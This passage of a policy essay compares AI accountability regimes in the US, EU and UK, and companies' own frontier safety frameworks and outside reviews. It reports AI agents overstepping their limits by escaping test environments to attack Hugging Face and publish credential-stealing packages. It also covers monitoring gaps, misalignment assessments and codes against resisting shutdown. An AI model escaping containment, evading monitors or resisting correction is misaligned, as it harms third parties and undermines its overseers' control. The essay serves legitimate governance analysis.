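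In the EU, the argument is about competitiveness. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. Their letter is weak evidence that the Act was holding them back, since most of its duties had not begun. Uncertainty is a better reason for delay, because companies cannot show that they meet unfinished standards, and smaller firms would have paid lawyers to guess at the requirements. But the Commission itself was responsible for some of the missing guidance, and 127 civil society organisations warned that the wider Omnibus package would weaken people's rights.

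Uncertainty was also why the British government chose none of the copyright options. Sunstein makes a similar argument about judges who lack information. It has some force for legislators, who can order studies as judges cannot, but it weakens if waiting produces no new evidence. Parliament had to put a deadline in the Act to make ministers publish the economic assessment. In Lord Holmes's article, Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, warns that "wait and see" turns into "whack-a-mole", and the October amendment to a cyber security bill fits her description.

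Legislators in every US state introduced AI bills in 2025, more than a thousand in all, but states adopted only about a hundred measures, many on narrow subjects such as deepfakes or the government's own use of AI. Supporters of federal pre-emption fear a patchwork of fifty sets of rules, and complying with all the state measures is a real cost for a small company selling hiring software nationwide. That cost would justify a single federal standard, but the 2025 ban on state AI rules did not contain one.

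City AM reports YouGov polling in which 96 per cent of British respondents supported audits of powerful AI systems, and nearly four in five wanted a regulator. Such polls rarely mention drawbacks, such as losing access to a popular chatbot, so support might fall in a real political fight. Even so, the results make it hard for ministers to blame voters for the delay in legislating.

The effect of lobbying is harder to measure, because spending does not prove influence. The political group Leading the Future, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light national rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. In Brussels, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory put the technology industry's lobbying at about €151 million a year. Even so, the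 Senate voted 99 to 1, and the British government dropped its copyright plan under pressure from musicians and writers, who had far less money than the AI companies. The musicians and writers stopped a change they disliked but did not get the licensing law they had asked for.

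## How much can agency guidance do without new law?

Regulators can publish advice much faster than legislators can pass a law, because they only have to explain how they read existing law. In May 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the American ban on job discrimination, explained how it would apply the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to hiring software. Its example was a personality test, scored by an algorithm, that 60 per cent of white applicants pass but only 30 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of one half. Under an old rule of thumb, a ratio below four-fifths is a sign of discrimination, and the EEOC suggested that employers ask their software vendors whether the vendors had checked this ratio.

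Checking a hiring test against the four-fifths rule costs less than defending a lawsuit, so a cautious company will fix a failing test without being ordered to. Passing does not guarantee that the company is safe in court, and the EEOC itself warned employers that judges do not always accept the rule. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the agency filed a brief arguing that Workday could be liable as an employment agency, as an indirect employer or as the employers' agent. Judge Lin rejected the employment agency argument and accepted the agent argument.

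The effect of guidance depends on companies expecting the regulator to act. Guidance gives a regulator no right to see a company's files; that requires a statute. A regulator with few staff seldom investigates, and any regulator's next head may withdraw its guidance. Bommasani and colleagues suggest reviewing the powers regulators already hold to find where they need new ones.

### What judges owe an agency's opinion

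American agencies used to have more influence over judges. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a judge who found a statute unclear had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable, even if the judge would have read the statute differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* (2024), a case brought by herring fishermen who objected to a rule that made them pay up to about $710 a day for government observers on their boats. The statute allowed the agency to require observers but did not clearly make the fishermen pay for them. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires courts to decide questions of law for themselves. He reasoned that an unclear statute does not show that Congress wanted the agency to settle its meaning.

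The ruling changed less for guidance than for formal rules, which an agency usually adopts after publishing a draft and inviting comments. The Court had already held in 2001 that most informal agency opinions did not qualify for *Chevron* deference. Courts assessed them, and still do, under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), which lets a judge weigh an agency's opinion by how thorough the agency was, how well it reasoned and whether it has been consistent. If an agency publishes a view under one president and deletes it under the next, judges have a good reason to disregard both positions.

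In 2024, many agencies lost a credible threat against companies that ignored their guidance. Before then, such a company risked the agency turning the guidance into a formal rule, which judges would probably uphold. Now the rule also has to match the judge's own reading of the statute, unless Congress has clearly given the agency discretion. The EEOC could never make this threat under the Civil Rights Act, because Congress gave it no power to write binding rules about what counts as discrimination.

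### What American agencies withdrew in 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had told agencies to write a lot of guidance. A week later the EEOC removed the document with the personality test and one about applicants with disabilities from its website. The commissioners had never voted on either, so removing them didn't require a vote.

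In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents. In one of them, from October 2024, the bureau had concluded that the Fair Credit Reporting Act applied when employers bought algorithmic scores of their workers from outside companies. Employers therefore needed a worker's permission to get a score and had to warn the worker before acting on a bad one. The bureau's leaders also tried that spring to cut its staff from about 1,700 to about 200, and were fighting lawsuits over the cuts. With only 200 staff, the bureau could have done little to act on the guidance even if it had kept it.

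The statutes did not change, so a rejected applicant can still sue under the Civil Rights Act, as Derek Mobley has. But in April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases about unequal effects without intent to discriminate, and the EEOC set out to close its pending cases of this kind by the end of September. Most cases that arise from hiring software are of this kind. The applicants who failed the personality test would now have to find a lawyer and pay for a statistician themselves.

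### Voluntary standards and voluntary tests

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency inside the Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework offers a process with four parts, which NIST calls govern, map, measure and manage, and does not interpret any law. A bank that followed it for a lending program would make somebody responsible for the program, write down whom it could harm, test its error rates for different groups, and decide what to repair or abandon. NIST does not check whether anyone has done this. It also sets no acceptable error rate, so two banks could follow the framework faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same program.

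A legislature can give agency guidance legal force. Under a Texas law in effect since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can defend itself by showing that it substantially followed NIST's framework for generative AI. A new government can also change the guidance. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

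NIST also houses the federal government's testing centre for advanced models. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its staff test models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give it access to new models before and after release. Congress has given CAISI no power to demand access to a model, order a fix or stop a release, so developers can decline to take part.

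### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can hold companies accountable under a statute that dates from 1914 and has banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" since 1938. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. Neither definition mentions technology. In 2023 the FTC used the ban against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition cameras had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for five years.

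In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 30 September, Walker reported that the FTC was investigating both companies (*AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, 2026), and on 15 October, Curi reported that it had issued subpoenas (*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites Curi's source as saying that each demand was more than fifty pages long and asked for marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents on security incidents and safeguards. The source also expected the FTC to question other AI organisations and make top executives testify.

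The request for marketing materials suggests how the FTC could apply a consumer law to these events. The break-in at Hugging Face does not by itself mean that anyone misled the people who pay for ChatGPT. But if a company told customers that it kept its models under control when it had reason to know otherwise, that claim may have been deceptive. Without such a claim, the FTC would probably have to argue unfairness and show that the break-ins caused consumers substantial injury.

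The FTC's power to punish is weaker than its power to investigate. It generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of the ban, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court removed its main way of winning refunds for consumers in court. Usually the company signs an order, often lasting twenty years, and pays penalties only if it breaks the order. The FTC can also cancel its own orders. In 2024 it ordered Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, to stop offering a service that could produce fake customer reviews. It cancelled that order in December 2025, after the AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC cases that might burden innovation.

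The same month, Trump's executive order on state AI laws directed the FTC to publish a policy statement on when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require AI systems to alter truthful answers. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge asked to strike down such a state law would not have to accept the FTC's view. Guidance alone cannot override state AI laws, a step the Senate rejected in July 2025.

### The EU's guidelines and code of practice

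European guidance on general-purpose models supplements binding law. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required the companies that make these models to keep technical documents, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act says the most capable models pose "systemic risk", and presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Makers of these models must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act describes all these duties briefly, and in July 2025 the Commission published two documents that explain them in more detail.

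The guidelines set out the Commission's reading of the Act. For instance, the Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 calculations and the model can generate language, images or video. The code of practice has chapters on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models only, safety and security. Independent experts drafted it after hearing from more than a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups. About two dozen companies had signed by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went well beyond what the Act required.

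LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that neither the code nor the guidelines bind a company or a court. The code is formally voluntary even though the Commission has approved it. But the guidelines do restrict the Commission. The Court of Justice held in 2005 that when the Commission publishes rules on how it will use its discretion, it cannot depart from them in a particular case without good reason. A company that had relied on the guidelines could raise that in its defence.

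The code is voluntary, but signing it has practical advantages. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories follow the code and to give them "increased trust". The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A company that has not signed, such as Meta, must still meet its duties under the Act, but it has to prove compliance another way and can expect more questions.

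Incident reporting relies heavily on the guidance, with uncertain results. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to a death or grave harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties to protect fundamental rights, or "serious harm to property or the environment". Legislators wrote that list for finished AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the rules on models. The Hugging Face break-in fits only the last category, if any, and LawAI notes that "property" seems to mean physical things, none of which the agents damaged. Read literally, the Act may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in.

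The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, and the code obliges signatories to report them. OpenAI, a signatory, reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. According to LawAI, the company did not report an earlier incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded a public registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. LawAI thinks the Commission's reading is right, because reporting is meant to show regulators dangers that only the developer knows about. A judge who prefers the literal wording could still reject that reading.

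It is also unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in falls under the Act, because the Act generally applies only to models on the EU market. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible for the break-in. Another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brings the whole incident within the Act, including the internal model's part in it. If only unreleased models had taken part, the argument for a duty to report would be much weaker.

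### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU's duties on general-purpose models had applied for a year before they became enforceable on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists the Commission's new powers to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the procedure, in force since 10 August. Developers must open their models to evaluators and can see the case file before the Commission fines them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who may know about incidents that a company has chosen not to report.

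The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that the office expected companies to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters another way. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in an interview reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some makers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside testing and how they monitor use. More than thirty companies received questions about copyright, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and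 then a fine.

On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, went further, telling journalists that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By then both OpenAI and Anthropic were in close contact with the Commission about the break-ins and had handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. A regulator without the power to make such requests, such as CAISI, would have had to rely on the documents the companies volunteered.

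The European Commission's questions grew more specific in the autumn. On 9 October it called a special meeting of its scientific panel of sixty independent experts to discuss models that escape their developers' control. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, which of them affected the EU and what the two companies had changed since. It asked, too, about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

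Formal proceedings had not begun by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that they could open that month or in January, though the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The companies have a serious defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think the exemption covers both break-ins. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure of risk assessment. The guidelines will not settle how far the exemption goes, so if the Commission fines either company, the Court of Justice will probably have to decide.

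The AI Office's power to evaluate models is also worth little unless it has people who can do the evaluations. Shortly before its new powers began, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news service Agence Europe. Campaign groups and researchers complained in an open letter, which Uuk summarises, that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

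### Existing regulators in the United Kingdom

British governments have asked existing regulators to deal with AI. A white paper of March 2023 gave them five principles to apply, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest a decision. It created no new regulator and put no legal duty on anyone to follow the principles, so each regulator's powers over AI depend on the statute it already enforces. The government later offered £10 million to help all the regulators prepare, a sum that a House of Commons committee called clearly insufficient in May 2024.

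The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, has the widest reach, because most AI systems use personal data. It publishes detailed guidance on AI, can demand documents and can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. In October 2023 it accused the owner of Snapchat of failing to assess the risks that its chatbot, My AI, posed to children. Guidance and the threat of enforcement led the company to carry out a new assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a penalty. No court ruled on what a proper assessment requires.

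The ICO had a harder time with Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sold searches to police forces. The ICO fined it £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine the next year, ruling that Clearview fell outside British data protection law because it was serving foreign police. In October 2025 a higher tribunal sided with the ICO on that point and sent the case back, but Clearview had still not paid any of the fine.

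Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. In November 2024 it wrote to technology companies that the Act applied to chatbots that search the web or let users share the chatbot's output. A chatbot that only held one-to-one conversations could fall outside the Act. Ofcom had no power to close that gap, and in February 2026 ministers accepted that legislation was necessary. By contrast, the Act plainly covers the social network X, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation in January 2026 after people used the chatbot Grok there to make sexualised images of women and children.

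The Financial Conduct Authority has declined to write special rules for AI. It relies on a general duty on firms to deliver good outcomes for their customers and on rules that make named senior managers answerable for their part of the business. This can work well in a bank, because the regulator knows which manager to question when a lending program goes wrong. But in January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised a "wait and see" approach and asked the authority to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much a manager must understand about an AI system.

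No one supervises hiring in this way across the whole economy. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law on a budget of about £17 million a year, and a rejected applicant usually has to bring a claim to an employment tribunal alone.

### The AI Security Institute

None of these regulators covers the safety of frontier models. The government has experts on the subject in the AI Security Institute, which it founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The institute is part of the technology department and has no statute of its own. It tests models before release by agreement with the developers, and can advise them and publish its findings. It cannot demand access to a model, require an incident report, order a change or fine anyone.

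The institute may see more this way than a regulator would, since developers have less reason to be guarded with testers who cannot punish them. But the developer decides what the testers see and whether to act on their advice. A test report can inform ministers, and possibly the public, but no law sets the standard the model is tested against.

### A legal statement on AI harms

British lawyers have also tried to clarify the law without waiting for Parliament or a test case. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is a group of judges, lawyers and academics that publishes opinions on how English law treats new technology. It published a draft statement on liability for AI harms in January 2026, when its chair was Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Master of the Rolls, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales.

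Its main conclusion is that ordinary private law already covers most cases. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot be liable, so somebody who suffers harm must find a responsible person or company. A contract may settle who is liable. Otherwise the claimant can sue for negligence, and must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused the harm. The taskforce did not think a company is automatically liable for its AI as an employer is for an employee, because that rule depends on a wrong committed by a person.

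If a surveyor uses an AI tool to value a house and the figure is badly wrong, the buyer can sue the surveyor, who still had to use reasonable skill in choosing the tool and checking its answer. Suing the developer is harder because the buyer has no contract with it, and English courts are reluctant to allow negligence claims for purely financial loss.

The statement does not bind judges, but the taskforce has influenced the courts before. In 2019 it concluded that cryptocurrency could be property, and within weeks a High Court judge adopted its reasoning in *AA v Persons Unknown*, a case about a ransom paid in Bitcoin. A clear opinion from senior lawyers may persuade companies to settle strong claims, and insurers can use it to price the risk. But such an opinion cannot fix weak law. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but it is doubtful whether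 software alone counts as a product. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, began a review in 2025. The EU has answered the question through legislation.

### Three regulators and one break-in

The comparison is clearest for a single event of the kind that happened in 2026, when a developer's agents broke out of a test and into another company's computers. The table leaves out criminal law and any private claim by the victim.

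| Part of accountability | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices; NIST's framework is voluntary | The AI Act's duty to assess and reduce risks, if the Act covers testing | None specific to frontier safety; data protection law if personal data leaks |
| Information | The FTC can issue subpoenas; CAISI depends on agreements | The AI Office can demand documents and access to models | The AI Security Institute depends on agreements |
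| Body that can judge | The FTC and the federal courts | The Commission, then the Court of Justice | The ICO for personal data; otherwise none |
| Consequence | Usually an order first, and penalties for breaking it | Fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, or removal from the market | Fines for data protection breaches only |

On paper the EU has all four parts, but the first is its weak point because the research exemption may take the event outside the Act. In the United States, the FTC has to stretch a standard written for advertisers and shops to cover a failure of containment. Even so, American investigators had sent fifty-page subpoenas by mid-October. No British body could have done that about the same break-in unless it involved personal data. The British gap is the widest, and better guidance would not narrow it much because no regulator there has a frontier safety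 law to interpret.

The order is different for a rejected job applicant, because discrimination law supplies a standard in all three places and the applicant lacks the employer's test results. An American may get them by court order after suing. An applicant in the EU can at least demand an explanation under the GDPR, while a British applicant may have to guess whether the hiring software was at fault.

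## Do companies' own rules fill the gap?

A British user of Claude or ChatGPT has no frontier safety law to rely on, but the chatbots' developers have written rules that apply wherever they operate. Some describe what a developer will do before it releases a dangerous model. Others cover how the model should behave, what customers may not do, or who pays when something goes wrong. Each rule sets a standard, which is the first of the four parts of accountability. The other three depend on who can check the company and what happens when it breaks its own rule.

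### Five kinds of rule

Frontier safety frameworks deal with the most severe harms. A developer names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping an amateur produce a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It tests its models and promises stronger safeguards when one crosses a threshold. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others followed. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and much of their content is still voluntary, though a few statutes now attach legal duties to them.

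Developers also write documents on how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, and use them in training. Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026 and took public comments for six weeks. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, list the code's four constraints: the models must never resist correction or shutdown, expand their scope without authorisation, adopt goals that nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. They approve of the rule on shutdown but note that it leaves open who decides to shut the model down. If a model breaks such a rule, the developer can retrain it, but the developer faces no penalty unless it has also broken a law, for instance by misleading its customers.

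OpenAI and Anthropic have usage policies that bind their customers and restrict the use of their models for high-stakes decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit unless a person reviews the result. This would help Anna, the rejected tenant in the earlier example, if the screening firm used one of these models and obeyed the policy. But she has no contract with the developer, so she could not enforce the policy, and she would probably never learn which model had scored her. The developer can close a customer's account for breaking the policy, but it then loses the income. It can also use its rules to defend itself, as OpenAI has done against the Raines by arguing that their son broke its terms of use. Enforcing a usage policy against a government can start a political fight, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon did.

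Companies use contract terms to set who pays when something goes wrong. OpenAI's standard consumer terms have capped its liability at the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the previous twelve months. American users must also take most disputes to a private arbitrator, whose decision sets no precedent for later cases, unless they opt out within 30 days. Such terms have less force in Europe. A British business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and a maker cannot use a contract to avoid liability under the EU's new Product Liability Directive. Business customers often get more generous terms. Since 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have offered indemnities, promising to cover a customer's costs if a copyright owner sues over a model's output. Customers can lose this protection if they switch off the built-in filters.

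Insurers set conditions too, and unlike developers, they lose money if their conditions are too weak. An insurer can demand an audit before it covers a company's chatbot and refuse to pay if the company concealed a problem. But insurers have little claims history to go on, and some would rather avoid the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

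| Kind of rule | Who writes and changes it | Who can check it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety framework | The developer, often with its board's approval | Staff and invited reviewers | Internal correction, bad publicity |
| Document on model behaviour | The developer | Anyone, for public models; staff and invited testers for internal ones | Retraining |
| Usage policy | The developer | The developer, from its customers' activity | A warning or a closed account |
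| Contract terms | The seller, though large customers can negotiate | Either party, then a court or arbitrator | Damages, up to any cap |
| Insurance conditions | The insurer, usually at renewal | The insurer, by questionnaire or audit | A refused claim or loss of cover |

Contracts and insurance policies are enforceable, but mainly by the people who signed them. Anyone else harmed by an AI system usually has to rely on the general law.

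### From threshold to decision at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, and one covers models that could sabotage the organisations that rely on them. The fourth covers AI that automates research, which Anthropic fears could bring about all the other dangers sooner.

A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities advance, and automation is plausibly the main cause. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3). At double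 the rate, the gain in one year would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

Anthropic has no fixed test for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Every three to six months, its staff use test results and other evidence to write a Risk Report on the models on sale and the riskiest of those that only employees use. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. The Risk Report of August 2026 still rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, finds the company less confident in that rating than before, because the models scored near the maximum on its best tests. Such tests can no longer distinguish a capable model from a dangerous one.

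After colleagues criticise the draft, it goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the company relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little danger because rivals' models are dangerous anyway.

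If the two executives conclude that a model has crossed the research threshold, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security projects, log and analyse all its critical development work, test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, and publish a Risk Report that at least one outside expert has reviewed. It also sets out what any developer ought to demonstrate at that point, including that neither a hostile state nor the developer's own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic recommends this stricter standard to the whole industry but does not promise to meet it alone.

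Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show it has contained the risk, in which case Anthropic must match their precautions. Neither promise applies if one rival is close behind and careless, though Anthropic says it may still choose to pause.

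The August report assessed Anthropic's models as of 15 July. One week before that date, the company had also revised the research threshold. Under the new wording, AI tools could make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be without crossing the threshold, as long as other factors kept overall progress steady or slowing. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend is not a sign of runaway acceleration. That is a defensible reading of the threshold's purpose, and the company published the change with its reasons, but it did not need any outsider's agreement to make it.

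### Scores and missed promises

Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments that companies made to the Biden administration into items that an outsider could verify, then scored sixteen companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 52 per cent. On keeping model weights secure, the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so the public can't tell a company that guards its weights well without disclosing it from one that does nothing.

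In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos (2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent, and a company that combined the best practices found in them would have reached 52 per cent. Companies generally did not put a number on the risk they would accept or specify a capability at which they would stop development. The criteria are demanding for a field with few accident statistics, so the low scores partly reflect how young the science is. But companies could specify a stopping point without those statistics.

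Neither study could examine what happened inside the companies, but some lapses were visible from outside. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report and published a brief report weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians then accused Google of breaking a pledge it had made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Google denied the accusation. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final safety framework and produced one in August. Neither company paid a penalty.

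The public learns of most other lapses from the company responsible. In its first compliance review, in 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days late, when its policy required one every three months. It had also left out some basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, and a dangerous model can look harmless without them. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

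The lapses in the August 2026 report were more serious. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter meant to catch dangerous requests, and changed an earlier rating on chemical and biological weapons as a result. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the same document, lists other lapses, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a training run that directly rewarded misaligned behaviour. He credits the company for disclosing them, though a less candid developer with the same problems would look safer.

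### How companies loosened their frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. But it weakened one safeguard by removing sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model, from the list of attackers that Anthropic's next security standard had to stop. The change took effect on 14 May 2025, and eight days later the company applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the greater danger came from large numbers of users getting past its filters.

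Anthropic dropped the commitment itself in February 2026, when it announced version 3.0 of what it called its voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). Since then it has separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one developer pauses while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the cautious one loses its ability to do safety research.

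*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), concludes that honesty about these constraints is better than a commitment the company would not keep. It welcomes the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting, and it warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The argument is reasonable, but it means that the earlier promise was least reliable when it mattered most, which was when keeping it would have let a rival get ahead.

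OpenAI had already revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such adjustment publicly and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, such as mass political manipulation, as a category of catastrophic risk under the framework.

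Some revisions strengthened the rules, at least in part. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In July it committed to disclosing every redaction in the public version, but it also narrowed access to the full text, which it had shared with all regular staff and now promises to at least 200 employees.

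### METR's reviews

METR, a Californian research group that tests AI models, helped to devise this kind of policy in 2023 and has since become the main outside examiner of how the policies work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a trial assessment of the risk that AI agents inside a developer escape its control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part voluntarily.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the argument did not adequately support the conclusion. METR later issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. So an outside reviewer can get a company to revise its reasoning, but Anthropic had decided months earlier to keep using the models.

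The October 2026 review dealt with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is present in all situations but undetected. The company concluded from these claims that the risk of catastrophe was low. In February it had called the risk "very low".

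Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the conclusion as their best guess, but mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their main reason for thinking the risk was low becomes weaker with each new model, since each is more capable than the last.

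The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight because they relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or cut any passage. It cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but reviewers who know a company can veto their work may write more cautiously.

Anthropic then accepted closer scrutiny. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the terms announced on 15 October. Anthropic gave six METR staff desks, company computers and almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors, and it gave up its veto over their published risk analysis.

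Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold details that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which redactions mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers cannot weigh most of the evidence themselves, so they have to choose whose judgement to trust.

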